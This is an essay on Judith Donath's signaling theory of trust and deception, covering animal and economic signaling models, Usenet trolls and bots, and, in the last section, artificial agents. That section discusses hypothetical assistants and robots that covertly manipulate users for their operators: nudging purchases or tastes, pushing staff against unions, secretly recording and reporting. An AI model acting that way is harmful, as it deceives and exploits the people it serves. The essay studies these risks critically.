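# Judith Donath's signaling theory of trust and deception, applied to artificial agents

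## Signaling theory: what keeps a signal honest

Judith Donath studies how people decide what to believe about one another. She founded the Sociable Media group at the MIT Media Lab and now works at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Her main tool is signaling theory, which comes from biology and economics and explains why some communication deserves belief. She applied it first to people online and later to robots, chatbots and other artificial agents.

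In *Judith Donath with Colleen Asper* (Asper, 2008), Donath says that most of what people want to know about each other is hidden, such as whether someone is nice, would make a good parent or really liked the cake. People rely instead on visible signs, such as a smile, a wedding ring or a résumé. But the sender of a sign often gains by misleading. An applicant who overstates his experience may get a better job, and a harmless insect with the colors of a poisonous one may put off a hungry bird. If too many senders cheat, receivers stop paying attention, and the sign becomes useless to honest senders too. Signaling theory tries to explain what keeps the rate of deception low enough to prevent this.

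Economists and biologists worked separately in the 1970s on what keeps signals honest. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence modeled a job market in which employers cannot see ability and so go by education. A degree can separate able from less able applicants if it is so hard for the less able to earn that the higher wage isn't worth the effort. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi asked why peacocks carry enormous tails, and he later asked why gazelles jump up and down in front of predators instead of running away. His answer, the handicap principle, was that waste makes the display believable because only a strong animal could survive it. Donath draws mostly on the biologists. In *Signals, cues and meaning* (Donath, 2011), a draft chapter with her fullest account of the theory, she explains that they looked more closely than the economists at the design of signals and at which qualities each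 kind can reliably indicate.

### Cues, signals and their kinds

In this vocabulary, a *quality* is a trait that others want to know about but cannot observe directly. A *cue* is anything perceivable from which they can infer it. A *signal* is a cue whose purpose is to communicate, whether evolution or a person's intention gave it that purpose. The carbon dioxide in a person's breath is a cue to a mosquito but not a signal, because people don't exhale in order to communicate. The same feature can be both. In Donath's example, the wearer of a fur coat means it as a signal of wealth, and a robber reads it as a cue to where the jewelry is.

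The distinction matters because only signals depend on an audience. People exhale whether or not mosquitoes are around to detect their breath, but a signal eventually disappears if nobody believes it.

Signals differ in what ties them to the quality they indicate. An *assessment signal* is reliable because producing it requires the quality. *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) gives the example of lifting a 500-pound weight, which a weaker person cannot do. A *handicap signal* is an assessment signal that proves the sender has a resource by spending it. A moose spends energy on its antlers, and the owner of a fast sports car spends money. The signal proves only that the sender has the resource being spent. The car's owner may hope to look rich and attractive, but the price guarantees only wealth.

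Other assessment signals, which biologists call indices, don't use up the quality they signal. The standard example is a tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach. The height of the scratches shows the tiger's size.

Only custom links a *conventional signal* to the quality it represents. Typing a false age into an online profile is as easy as typing the real one. Anyone can buy a siren, put it on a car and speed through traffic, but the law, rather than the price of sirens, discourages most people from trying.

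These categories are less secure among humans than among animals, because an assessment signal is hard to fake only until someone invents an easier way to fake it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper joked that their tiger example would fail if small tigers learned to stand on boxes. Donath takes the point seriously because people often do the equivalent when they rent expensive cars or buy imitation diamonds.

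### The condition for honesty

Donath reserves "honest" for a single use of a signal and "reliable" for the signal in general, while biologists often use the two words interchangeably. Either way the condition is the same. Let *B* be the benefit of being believed, *c*ₕ the cost of the signal to a sender who has the quality, and *c*𝒹 the cost to one who lacks it. The signal separates the two when

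*c*ₕ < *B* < *c*𝒹

The left half gives honest senders a reason to signal at all. The right half gives the others a reason not to.

Suppose that half of a woman's acquaintances care about her and half are indifferent, and she can't tell which. A thoughtful letter earns its sender goodwill worth 3 units. Writing it takes a caring friend effort worth 1 unit, because he remembers what she has been going through and wants to say something about it. It takes an indifferent acquaintance effort worth 5, because he has to learn all this and then feign interest. The friend gains 2 units overall by writing, while the acquaintance would lose 2. Only friends write, so when she gets a letter, she can be certain that its sender cares about her.

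A difference in cost does not keep a signal honest if the reward exceeds even the higher cost. If her goodwill became worth 6, perhaps because she had inherited money, a false friend would gain 1 by writing. Everyone would write, and she would be back at even odds, although the letter would still cost a false friend five times what it costs a true one. Donath makes the same point about cosmetic surgery. Looking young is free at 20 and very expensive at 60, yet plenty of people pay because the reward is even greater.

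A signal can also break down partially. Suppose one in five of the indifferent acquaintances writes so fluently that a letter costs him only 2. Out of 100 acquaintances, 50 friends and 10 impostors now write, so five in six letters come from friends. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a mistake harms the reader. People put up with insincere compliments, which are common but do little harm, while adults posing as teenagers in a teen chat group do serious harm even when there are few of them.

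### Cheap signals that are honest

A signal that takes little to produce, whether or not it is true, can still be trusted if a penalty after the lie is enough to deter liars. If everyone could send a free printed card instead of the letter, all the acquaintances would send one and she would learn nothing from it. But suppose she and her friends detect four in ten false cards and then drop the sender, who loses 10 units as a result. Sending a false card now loses him 4 units on average and gains him 3, so only friends send cards. If she and her friends caught only two in ten, the expected loss would be 2, and the cards would be worthless again.

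A male house sparrow's dark bib seems to work roughly this way. It indicates his rank and takes almost no resources to grow. In experiments Donath describes, researchers used shoe polish to give low-ranking birds the large bibs of high-ranking ones. Other sparrows deferred to them at first, then challenged them, found them weak and attacked them repeatedly. *How online misinformation works* (2025) uses such badges of rank to make the same distinction between the cost of making a dishonest signal and the cost of its consequences.

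Someone has to impose penalties, which takes time and risks retaliation. The punisher must also know whom to punish. *Signaling Identity* (Donath, 2007), the plan for a book on the subject, lists what this requires: recognizing an individual, remembering what they did, and being able to tell others. A police badge is easy to copy but is still a mostly honest signal because impostors can expect punishment. That protection weakens where senders can shed their names, as they often can online.

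*Receiver cost* is the time, effort or risk a receiver takes on to check a signal. Glancing at a uniform takes almost no effort, while judging a specialist's competence may take years of training. The biologists Tim Guilford and Marian Stamp Dawkins proposed that conventional signals survive, despite being less reliable, partly because they are easier to read. People normally let in a gas company's meter reader who has a uniform and an ID, but after a few attacks by fake meter readers, they check much more carefully.

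### Must an honest signal be costly?

Zahavi thought that honest signals had to be costly, but early mathematical models failed to support his claim. Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic selection should favor males with one leg and one eye. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a model in which honest displays were costly, and most biologists then accepted Zahavi's claim.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals need not be costly to honest senders. Their simplest example is a signal that has no cost up to the sender's true quality and is fatal above it. Every sender then advertises its true quality, at no cost. Real costs don't jump like that, so they also considered costs that vary smoothly. A sender of quality *q* who advertises *q*′ receives a benefit *H* that depends on the receiver's response, minus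 a cost *D*(*q*, *q*′). Honesty requires the benefit minus the cost to be greatest at *q*′ = *q*, where the extra benefit of a slight exaggeration must equal its extra cost. This condition fixes how steeply the cost rises around the honest level, but the cost of the honest signal itself can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Lachmann and colleagues argue that the peacock has a tail and the sparrow only a bib because sparrows can check the signal and peahens can't. A sparrow that doubts another's bib can start a fight. A peahen choosing a mate for his genes won't know the result until her chicks grow up, which is too late to punish a false tail, so the deterrent has to come from growing the tail itself. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals when they meet only once, when nobody can verify the quality being signaled, and when the gain from a lie exceeds any likely penalty.

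Szabolcs Számadó, one of the three, has pressed the criticism further. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model never supported Zahavi. In that model weak males pay more than strong ones for each increase in display, and the strong display because it pays them to, in spite of the cost. Waste plays no part. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then derived the general form of the cost function for games of this type. Let *z* be the amount of some resource that the sender gets, *ẑ* the amount the receiver would want to give a sender of that quality, and *B*(*z*) the sender's benefit. When costs and benefits simply add, honesty needs an extra term *T*:

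*T* = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …, with *ε* > 0

When this is added to *B*, the slope at *ẑ* is zero and the curvature is −2*ε*, so the sender does best by asking for exactly what the receiver wants to give. The first term, *D*, is the amount an honest signal adds to its sender's payoff, whatever the receiver does, and it does not affect either condition. It can be negative, zero or positive, so an honest signal can be costly, cost-free or beneficial in itself. Grafen's result that honest signals are costly came from two further assumptions, that cost always rises with the strength of the signal and that the lowest-quality senders send no signal and incur no cost.

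The same is true of the letter. If the caring friend enjoys writing, so that his cost is −1 instead of 1, he gains 4, the indifferent acquaintance still loses 2, and the letter is as informative as before. But if the friend's cost rose to 4, he would stop writing. The signal therefore limits how high the honest sender's cost can be, but not how low. This is a little weaker than the claim by Számadó and colleagues that such costs are irrelevant to honesty.

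Some experimental support comes from *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), in which 196 students in Budapest played a game. A computer secretly made each sender high- or low-quality. The sender chose one of two arbitrary signs, and a receiver who saw only the sign decided whether to hand over a resource. The resource was worth 1,200 forints to any sender. The receiver earned the same for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. The experimenters varied how much more one sign cost than the other.

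| Extra cost of the dearer sign (forints) | Signs that matched the sender's type | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| 1,500 for both types | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| 200 for high quality, 1,500 for low | 71.0% | 58.1% |

Only the last row meets the honesty condition, since 1,200 lies between 200 and 1,500, and it is the only row where receivers did better than chance. Separately, the experimenters made the more expensive sign cost high-quality senders 100 forints, cost them nothing, or earn them 100. Honesty was 60.3%, 57.0% and 59.4%, respectively, with no significant difference.

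This is decent evidence that the difference in costs matters. It is weaker evidence that the honest sender's own cost doesn't matter, because that cost varied by only 200 forints, compared with a prize of 1,200 and a deterrent of 1,500. Defenders of Zahavi could also object that the change affected the price of both signs equally for the high-quality sender, whereas his handicap is a cost that comes with the display itself. Even in the best condition, receivers were wrong about 42% of the time.

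Evidence from animals is mixed but tends to support the same conclusion. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which peacocks with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) found no harm to young birds that begged at higher rates than those in 83% of earlier studies. By contrast, *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) still treats the handicap principle as established, and cites an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted only when signals were costly. That result may not do much to decide between the two theories, because both would predict more honesty if the experiment also raised the cost for cheats.

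*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) raises a different challenge. In its simulations of a standard signaling game, populations rarely evolved handicaps and far more often evolved partly honest signaling, something like the letter that is right five times in six. The mathematics of honest equilibria shows that full honesty can last once it exists, but not that a population will reach it.

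### Donath's rule after the criticism

Donath's *Notes on signaling theory* (2005) reports as widely accepted that the extra costs in signals guarantee their reliability, and her 2011 chapter still puts this idea at the heart of the theory. The idea is wrong as a general account of honest signals. Donath could have seen the problem, since the reading list in *Signaling Identity* includes the 2001 paper by Lachmann and colleagues.

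The criticism does not apply to Donath's working rule, stated in *Signals in Social Supernets*, that "the costs of deceptively producing the signal must outweigh the benefits". This rule concerns the liar's cost, not the honest sender's. It is close to what Számadó and his colleagues want to replace the handicap principle with. In December 2025 he, István Zachar and Dustin Penn published a general "Signalling Trade-Off Theory" of honest and dishonest signals, which RECENS's *New publication by Szabolcs Számadó et al* (2025) summarizes. Donath's categories already allowed for honest signals with little or no extra cost: the tiger's scratch costs a big tiger nothing extra, and the sparrow's bib costs every sparrow little.

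In Donath's rule, the cost of "producing" a signal has to include penalties that come later, or the rule would fail for her own example of the siren. The rule also omits the honest sender's side, which the 2011 version adds: a reliable signal is "beneficial to produce truthfully, yet prohibitively costly to produce falsely". The benefits have to be the liar's own, which may be smaller than an honest sender's. Hardly anyone wants to pass as a supporter of a candidate they dislike, so Donath can count a campaign bumper sticker as reliable although it is cheap and nobody polices it. Her rule treats a signal as something one either sends or doesn't, so it is too coarse for signals that come in degrees, like the length of a tail. For those, one has to compare the gain from exaggerating a little more with the cost of doing so.

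## Donath's studies of identity online, 1999 to 2014

Donath first applied signaling theory to Usenet, a worldwide collection of text discussion groups that began in 1979. In *Netnews*, Bellovin (2023), who helped create Usenet, calls it arguably the first social network. No company or central computer ran it. Each site passed new messages to its neighbors until the messages reached every site. Readers chose among newsgroups on subjects such as motorcycles or weddings, and in most of them expected people to be who they said they were.

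*Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* (Donath, 1999) is a book chapter that Donath had drafted by 1996 and that some lists date to 1998. In it, she quotes posts from many newsgroups and interprets them closely, an approach she calls ethnographic. Such posts can show that a certain kind of deception happened and how readers reasoned about it, but not how common it was, because nobody noticed the most successful deceptions. Donath herself says it is impossible to know how often Usenet posters lied about such things as their age. A collection of examples also can't show which cost or penalty kept the other posters honest.

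### Signs of identity in a post

Every post showed an email address, and readers drew conclusions from the part after the @ sign. A post about oceanography had more authority if it came from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, although a temporary receptionist there could have written it. When someone offered "BIG $$$" for help with breaking into a commercial program, a reader pointed out that nobody with that kind of money would be writing from Cleveland Freenet.

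A false claim was also riskier from a university address than from a commercial one. Universities had disciplined and even expelled students for what they did online, while a commercial service such as America Online (AOL) could only close the account.

Many people ended their posts with a signature, a few lines that their software added automatically. In a newsgroup on computer security, where a question about a flaw might come from someone planning a break-in, people gave their job title and office phone number. Anyone could type a false title, but readers could easily check it by calling the number. Programmers often signed with a joke in the form of an error message. Copying someone else's joke was easy too, but the copier risked a public accusation of plagiarism.

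Writing style was harder to control. A man can type that he is a woman in a second, but he then has to keep up a convincing voice. One mailing list warned newcomers that they could recognize a notorious member by favorite words such as "pseudospoofing", whatever name he used. Donath suggests that style might count as an assessment signal, because it can take years of living a role to learn to play it. But she leaves open whether typed messages are rich enough for that experience to show.

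### Trolls and other deceivers

Donath discusses four kinds of deception, which overlap. Trolls pretend to share a group's interests in order to start a fight. In category deception, people falsely claim to belong to a category, such as women or expert hackers. Impersonators pose as a particular person. Others conceal who they are, often for good reasons, such as wanting to discuss their depression without an employer finding out.

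Donath describes a troll who used the name keffo. In a newsgroup about cats, keffo claimed to be a girl in eighth grade and suggested spraying cats with hydrogen peroxide to stop them from clawing furniture. Some readers immediately suspected a troll, since the group had seen many pranks. Others thought she meant well and didn't know how much the spray would hurt, which her age made plausible. A few found the idea reasonable until better-informed readers explained the danger to a cat's eyes.

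The usual advice was to ignore trolls, but if everyone had ignored keffo, someone might have tried the peroxide. One reader wrote to keffo privately twice and got back only profanity. As keffo's posts became more hostile, readers complained to the administrator of the system keffo used. The administrator closed the account and told them that keffo was a male university student.

Keffo lost nothing by giving a false age, and it made readers somewhat more patient with him. Those who tried to find out more got insults. They could stop him only because the administrator could connect the account to a person, which they could not do themselves.

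Often nobody could establish whether a poster was sincere. Someone who signed as Derick Nichols, a student at Tulane University, asked the motorcycle newsgroup whether a very powerful Kawasaki would make a good first bike, and added that his father would buy him anything. Most readers decided that he was a troll, and several pointed out that a college student should have a university address instead of an AOL one. The address was weak evidence because, as Donath also reports, people paid for private accounts to keep their opinions from their employers. Nobody established who Derick was, so we don't know whether the readers judged him correctly.

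Such mistakes hurt honest people. In groups that had seen many trolls, readers sometimes attacked newcomers for asking naive questions. The harm from real trolls varied by group. Motorcyclists treated trolling as a game and complained mainly that Derick's bait was too obvious. In the wedding newsgroups, a poster called Ultimatego sneered at people with small budgets, and others became reluctant to ask about painful subjects such as a parent who refused to attend.

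Donath's best evidence that signaling costs matter comes from two newsgroups about hacking. Anyone could post to alt.2600, and many of its posts were boasts about petty crimes. Alt.hackers was set up as a moderated group but had no moderator, so people could post only if they could work out how to bypass the system. Its posts were mostly informative, with far less boasting. Signaling theory predicts this difference when a post itself proves skill. But Donath did not count posts, and a less accessible group may attract fewer braggarts for other reasons.

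Donath's treatment of photographs is less convincing. A member of a weightlifting newsgroup posted an impressive picture of himself and challenged a rival, "Barry", to do the same. Donath calls the picture an assessment signal, but a weak man can post a picture of a strong one. She herself says in *Being real* (Donath, 1999), an essay on whether people can know whom they are talking to online, that a false picture is as easy to supply as a false statement about one's sex, so a stored image proves only that the sender chose it.

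A signal can also become unreliable when the technology changes. Early Usenet software inserted the sender's address automatically, and only an expert could alter it. Later programs let people type any name and address they liked. This made it easy to evade killfiles, the filters readers used to hide posts from people they disliked. One reader gave up when his filter file passed 10 kilobytes, about half of it taken up by one man's aliases.

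### Friends who vouch for a profile

By 2007 many people were using social network sites, where each member has a profile and a public list of friends. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had argued that technology could not enlarge social groups, because people would still have to meet in person to establish trust. In *Signals in Social Supernets*, Donath asks whether public lists of friends might prove him wrong.

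A profile on its own is easy to fake. But if a woman's profile says she is a surgeon and links to 30 of her colleagues, they can see the claim and would probably object if it were false. Knowing this discourages her from lying. The links are therefore evidence that her profile is honest, but only by her circle's standards. Friends who enjoy inventing characters may link to a profile that isn't factually true.

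This works only if people care whom they link to. Suppose half the requests a man receives come from people he knows and half from fake profiles. If he accepts 90% of the real ones and 10% of the fakes, nine in ten of his links are genuine. If he has so little to lose by linking that he accepts 90% of both, only half are genuine, and a link no longer helps anyone tell a real profile from a fake. Fake profiles can also link to one another, so a long list of friends proves little unless the viewer has reason to trust the people on it.

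The four sites below made false links difficult to different degrees.

| Site | What it required | What this did to false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Orkut | One click to request a link | Almost nothing |
| LinkedIn | The other person's email address | Made them harder, except where the address was public |
| Sconex, for high school students | Answers to questions about the school, such as the color of the third-floor lockers | Made it harder for outsiders to pose as students |
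| aSmallWorld | No special knowledge, but members could lose their networking privileges if others declined their requests | Punished them afterwards |

Sconex comes closest to the ideal in signaling theory, because its questions were very easy for real students and could stop an outsider, at least until a student shared the answers. But correct answers showed only that someone knew the school, not that two students were friends. The penalty at aSmallWorld applied to friendship directly, but it depended on members' willingness to turn strangers down. It may also have deterred honest people who were unsure whether an acquaintance remembered them.

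### Receiver costs and the danger of convenience

Viewers can look for better evidence than the profile itself by checking whether someone's friends are real, or whether all the comments on a page arrived at once. But this takes time, so most people just read the profile. Donath compares their choice to that of a female frog, who judges males by their calls. The longer she listens, the better she can judge, but the more likely a snake is to eat her. Where there are many snakes, she may settle for a shorter and less reliable call.

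Donath's remedy is to make the reliable evidence easier to see. She and Dietmar Offenhuber designed Comment Flow, which animates the comments passing between members of a site so viewers can quickly see who really talks to whom. A spammer would then have to fake a history of conversations as well as a profile. But Donath expects that once people know others can see these patterns, they will start to manage them, and an unintended cue will become a signal they can manipulate.

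Designers usually try to save people effort, but Donath warns that this effort may be what makes a signal reliable. Someone who visits a friend's page every day to say hello shows that the friendship is worth the time, which greetings sent by a program would not show. Making useful information easier to find doesn't weaken a signal in this way, because people want the information for its own sake. Designers have to work out what effort is only an inconvenience and what effort people rely on to judge each other.

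That is hard to do, because the same cost can mean different things. An unemployed acquaintance may write every day while a close but busy friend rarely does. In an August 2007 draft of the paper, Donath adds that some celebrities had employees or software keep up with their online friends. She asks whether this is deception or entertainment, and when people want the feeling behind a friendship rather than only its form.

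Donath calls the paper a theoretical framework and says it was too early for clear evidence that these sites had transformed society. She compares the sites' rules but does not measure how many links on each were false. She cites an article in the magazine *Haute Living* for the claim that aSmallWorld's members were careful about their requests.

Some of her ideas could be tested, however. She suggests that some young people posted pictures of their drug use or underage drinking to show that they had nothing to fear. This explanation would be easy to make up after the fact, and she lists other possible motives, including ignorance of the risk. But a warning could help distinguish these two motives, because it should stop people who didn't know about the danger and encourage those who wanted to look daring.

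### Reputation without real names

*The Social Machine* (Donath, 2014) is about designing places for people to meet online. It covers maps of conversations and social networks, "data portraits" that depict people through data by and about them, and ways to show users whether they are in public or in private. Donath had found on Usenet that people's character and intentions are harder to perceive online than face to face, and the same problem underlies the book. One remedy she discusses is showing a person's history of interactions.

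Such a history can make people accountable without revealing their names. Harvard Magazine's *Can Pseudonyms Make Better Online Citizens?* (2014) reports that Donath argues against using real names for most online interactions. She thinks pseudonyms protect privacy and, if well managed, can strengthen a community. Her Usenet chapter had already distinguished them from full anonymity. A person who posts under the same invented name for years builds a reputation that an anonymous message lacks.

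A woman who has spent years answering questions under a pseudonym has a reason to stay honest, because she would lose the reputation she built if others caught her lying. That risk won't deter someone who can start again under a new name and be trusted at once, or someone who built up a good name in order to exploit it in a single large fraud. Donath's displays of personal history help with the first problem by showing readers that a name is new.

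The companies that run social media may not want the costs that make signals reliable. In a review of the book for the journal *Leonardo*, Will Luers writes that Facebook does not care what people post as long as they post often. If he is right, a company has a reason to make posting and linking as easy as possible, even when readers learn less as a result.

### Serdar Argic and early bots

Donath was also interested in programs that pass for people. In *Being real*, she retells the story of Lara, who met a chatbot called Julia in an online game. Lara first took Julia for a boring person who talked only about hockey, and then for someone with a mental handicap. She realized that Julia was a program when it repeated some answers word for word. Donath thinks Lara would probably have kept looking for a human explanation if she had not once written dialogue for a friend's bot.

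Usenet readers had to make the same judgment about "Serdar Argic", whom Donath describes as a program. Under this name, someone flooded newsgroups with rants that denied the Armenian genocide. Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* reports hundreds of replies a day, often sent to ten or more newsgroups at once, and attributes them to a fairly simple program that scanned other people's posts. The magazine dates the replies to around 1988, while How We Get To Next's *Talking With Bots* places them only before April 1994.

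Other accounts support Donath's description. According to Armeniapedia's *Serdar Argic*, readers gradually agreed that Argic was a program because the replies followed a repeating pattern and did not distinguish Turkey the country from the bird. People who mentioned their Thanksgiving turkey could get a reply about Armenian conspiracies. This is good evidence that software chose which posts to answer, but a person may have edited some of the replies, and somebody must have written the program and supplied its opinions.

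That person's identity is less certain. In a joking message to a mailing list in 1996, Kevin Prigge, a programmer at the University of Minnesota, said he had heard that Argic was a computer science graduate student there. This is hearsay, but compatible with the other accounts, since a student could have written the program. Readers who worked out from the turkeys that they were arguing with software still did not know who was running it.

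## Donath's argument about artificial agents

In May 2007 Donath outlined a book on signaling, with a final chapter about software agents, robots and other "not quite human" company. The chapter would start with two classic cases. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He expected it to show that conversation is poor evidence of intelligence. To his dismay, people took to it enthusiastically and even proposed it as a replacement for human therapists.

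In her plan, Donath describes the issues Turing raised as "essentially signaling questions". Nobody can observe thought directly, so a judge in Turing's game has to infer it from typed replies. Those replies are good evidence only if something that doesn't think would struggle to produce them, but ELIZA, a very simple program, produced passable ones. Donath adds that the right test depends on what a person wants to know. Someone confiding in an agent may want to know if it feels empathy, while a traveler may only want to know if it has an accurate train schedule.

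She returned to the subject in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (Donath, 2018), in the handbook chapter *Ethical Issues in Our Relationship with Artificial Entities* (2020), and in a November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University. These texts seldom use the technical names for types of signals. Where this section uses those names, it restates her argument in the terms of her earlier work.

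### Why a machine's manner is weak evidence

Donath calls a calm manner and a direct gaze reasonably reliable, though not infallible, signs that a person is trustworthy, because the person's thoughts and feelings help to produce them. A robot has the same manner because its designer chose it, and the designer could have chosen it for a robot with any purpose. A cute robot kitten can transmit everything it hears to strangers. A robot that asks about your feelings may look the same and ask the same questions whether it is running a therapy program or looking for weaknesses that a marketing company can use.

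The robot's gaze is a conventional signal, because only the designer's decision connects it to any real goodwill. Unlike the siren or the police badge, it is usually not regulated by law.

The claim about human expressions is less certain than the 2018 text suggests. Donath notes in her book plan that people disagree about how reliable facial expressions are, and even about what they express. But her argument requires only that a person's manner tells us something about their intentions and a machine's manner tells us less. It also doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious, because a designer could set even a conscious robot to smile every ten minutes. Donath assumes that current robots are not conscious and leaves open whether future ones could be.

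People respond to these signs anyway. Donath cites a 1996 experiment in which people answered questions about themselves, supposedly for career guidance. They were more honest when the questions came as plain text, and presented themselves more favorably when the computer had a human face and voice. This shows that people wanted to make a good impression on the face, but not that they trusted it. In a 2014 study of energy saving, which is closer to her point, approval or disapproval from a fairly primitive robot persuaded people more than factual feedback did.

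Perhaps these people knew they were taking part in a performance. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whom Donath discusses, described everyday life as a series of performances that audiences help to keep up. Donath accepts much of this in her book plan. Someone who dislikes a friend's cookies still has to sound sincere when thanking the friend, and people are sometimes content with polite behavior whatever the other person actually thinks or feels.

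In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) develop a similar idea by comparing a social robot to a ventriloquist's dummy. They say people see the machinery, take it as the depiction of a character and pretend to interact with that character. In Denmark, a robot that served drinks said "Cheers!" to a woman, who raised her glass and answered in English. She then spoke Danish to her companions, which would have been rude in front of a real English-speaking waiter. One of the companions never played along. Across the studies that Clark and Fischer cite, between 40% and 97% of people returned a robot's greeting.

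This variation is evidence against Donath's claim that seeing a mind in a social robot takes only "passive acquiescence", since some people decline to see one. But people can recognize a performance and still be moved by it. Clark and Fischer describe a study in which about 20% of 150 students cried at a film scene about a mother whose daughter had died, although they knew it was fiction.

People can also recognize a puppet without knowing who the puppeteer is. Clark and Fischer think people hold someone responsible for a robot's conduct, much as a customer holds a bakery responsible for what its server does. But they acknowledge that the people in charge of a robot are harder to identify because its controls, unlike a ventriloquist's, are hidden.

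### AIBO and Alexa

An agent's manner is a poor guide to what it will do, so Donath asks who controls it and what they want. She compares AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006, with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

AIBO's engineers tried hard to make it seem alive. It had "moods" that affected its behavior, it learned from its owner, and it paused before some responses as if it were thinking. Owners became so attached that a Japanese temple held a funeral for 19 broken AIBOs in 2015. Donath grants that this design was manipulative, since it gave an illusion of feeling. But AIBO's makers wanted people to like the robot and play with it, and they did not use the attachment to sell anything else or to extract secrets.

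Alexa came in a plain round speaker, with a pleasant human voice and a direct connection to Amazon's store. Donath cites a 2016 forecast that Alexa could bring Amazon more than $11 billion in revenue by 2020, including $7 billion from purchases made through the assistant. Amazon added each request to its record of the customer's earlier searches and purchases. Donath contrasts Alexa's users, whom she calls customers, with the people who bought and owned an AIBO.

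An owner could not have learned the intentions of AIBO's makers from its wagging tail, because a robot dog that behaved identically could have sent household conversations to advertisers. To judge those intentions, Donath relies on other evidence, such as the engineers' published accounts of their goals and the fact that Sony's business was to sell the dog. Even good intentions offered owners limited protection, because the engineers did not run Sony. New management ended the product in 2006, and after Sony stopped supporting it in 2014, owners had to rely on private repairers who took parts from broken AIBOs.

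Donath expected most operators to have goals that conflict with their users' interests, mainly because of money. AIBO was popular but cost too much to make. Advertising had solved similar problems since at least 1836, when the French newspaper *La Presse* used it to lower its price and gain readers. She predicted that companion robots would become an advertising medium too. A robot could slowly reveal certain tastes through its comments on music or the news, without obvious sales pitches, and its owner might adopt those tastes to please it.

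Payment is only a rough guide to whether someone is a service's customer or its product. Donath's 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future repeats the saying that people who don't pay are the product, but the Alexa forecast included $4 billion from device sales, so its users did pay. In the same essay, she imagines an assistant that an employer buys to help its staff focus, and that also nudges them to work long hours and reject unions.

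Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, supports Donath's focus on the people behind the machine. He argues that deception by a robot is really deception by a human, who uses the robot like a costume at a masquerade. He also defines deception by its effect on the person deceived, so it can happen without intent to mislead. For example, a well-meaning designer might give a robot an attentive gaze that leads people to conclude it understands them, a case Donath's question can miss.

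The philosopher John Danaher puts less weight than Donath on what lies behind a robot's behavior. He holds that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, people should treat it as having that status. *Robot Betrayal* argues that a robot that seems to have feelings it lacks is not best understood as deceptive. Danaher worries much more about robots that conceal something they do have, such as an ability to record, which he calls betrayal. Donath's example of a robot dog that reports a boy's secrets fits that description, so the two agree about the worst case.

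They disagree about how far consistent behavior can justify trust. Suppose a sponsored assistant gives the same advice as a loyal one except on questions about the sponsor's products, which make up one in 50. After 20 questions, about two-thirds of its users will have seen only what a loyal assistant would have done, and the other third may not have noticed the difference. Good behavior is informative mainly when the operator would have gained from bad behavior, and users often can't tell when that is. An operator can also change the software overnight, after years of good conduct.

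### When machines write the letter

In the earlier example, a thoughtful letter earned its sender 3 units but cost a friend 1 and a false friend 5, so only friends wrote. Suppose artificial agents now write the letters, and half of their operators mean well while the other half want to exploit the reader's trust. The software can recall the reader's troubles and express sympathy at a cost of 0.01, whatever the operator intends. Every operator gains 2.99 by sending a letter, so they all send one, and the reader again has even odds that the operator behind a letter means well.

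A large enough penalty would deter lying despite its low cost. But suppose the reader detects only one false letter in ten, and a dishonest operator gets its 3 units even when caught. The average penalty per false letter has to exceed 2.99 units, so the penalty for each detected letter has to exceed 29.9 units, about ten times what the operator gets from the letter. The operator is unlikely to lose that much if the reader merely stops using the agent.

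Readers can deter deception more easily by sharing what they find. If an operator sends false letters to 1,000 people, at least one of them will almost certainly detect the deception. If that person can warn the rest, a total penalty just above 2,990 units is enough to deter the operator. That is about 2.99 units per reader, which the operator might well lose if all of them left. But the readers have to know that their letters came from the same operator, and the operator can make that difficult by running agents under many names.

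Letters from people also become less informative. In her essay for Imagining the Digital Future, Donath imagines an assistant that whispers in its user's ear at a party, supplying a vague acquaintance's name, the names of the acquaintance's children and something suitable to say. In the letter example, an indifferent acquaintance had to work to learn such things. If an assistant reduces his effort from 5 units to less than 3, he will write too, and the reader will no longer know which of her human correspondents care about her.

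Donath worries more that the assistant's sponsors will also influence what people say to each other, so that users become agents of the machine. A friend might then pass on a sponsor's message without realizing it. Sætra fears that trust in general will gradually decline, because people who have learned from being deceived may cooperate less with everyone.

### Care and competence

Donath writes much more about whether an agent cares, or is on the user's side, than about whether it is competent. In 2018 she mainly warns that a machine may be able to do more than its appearance suggests. In her 2023 essay she mentions that AI programs cite false information, but she attributes this to their training data and moves on to deliberate influence.

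Her reasoning can extend to competence, although she does not develop it that way. A person who talks fluently about a disease has often studied medicine, because it takes years to learn to talk that way. A language model can write just as fluently when its answer is wrong, so its fluency is weaker evidence of knowledge than a person's. Signs unrelated to knowledge can also make an agent seem competent. Clark and Fischer cite a 2012 study in which a robot used different combinations of gaze, gestures, posture and vocal expression. In general, the more of these it used, the more competent people thought it was and the more often they followed its advice.

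An agent's competence is easier to check than its loyalty to the user. A traveler can compare the train times an agent gives with the departures at the station. A program that solves a hard problem shows that it can, just as lifting a heavy weight shows strength, so the solution is an assessment signal. No single helpful act proves loyalty in this way, because a disloyal agent can perform it too. Operators and users also both benefit from accurate train times, but they may want different things when the user asks what to buy.

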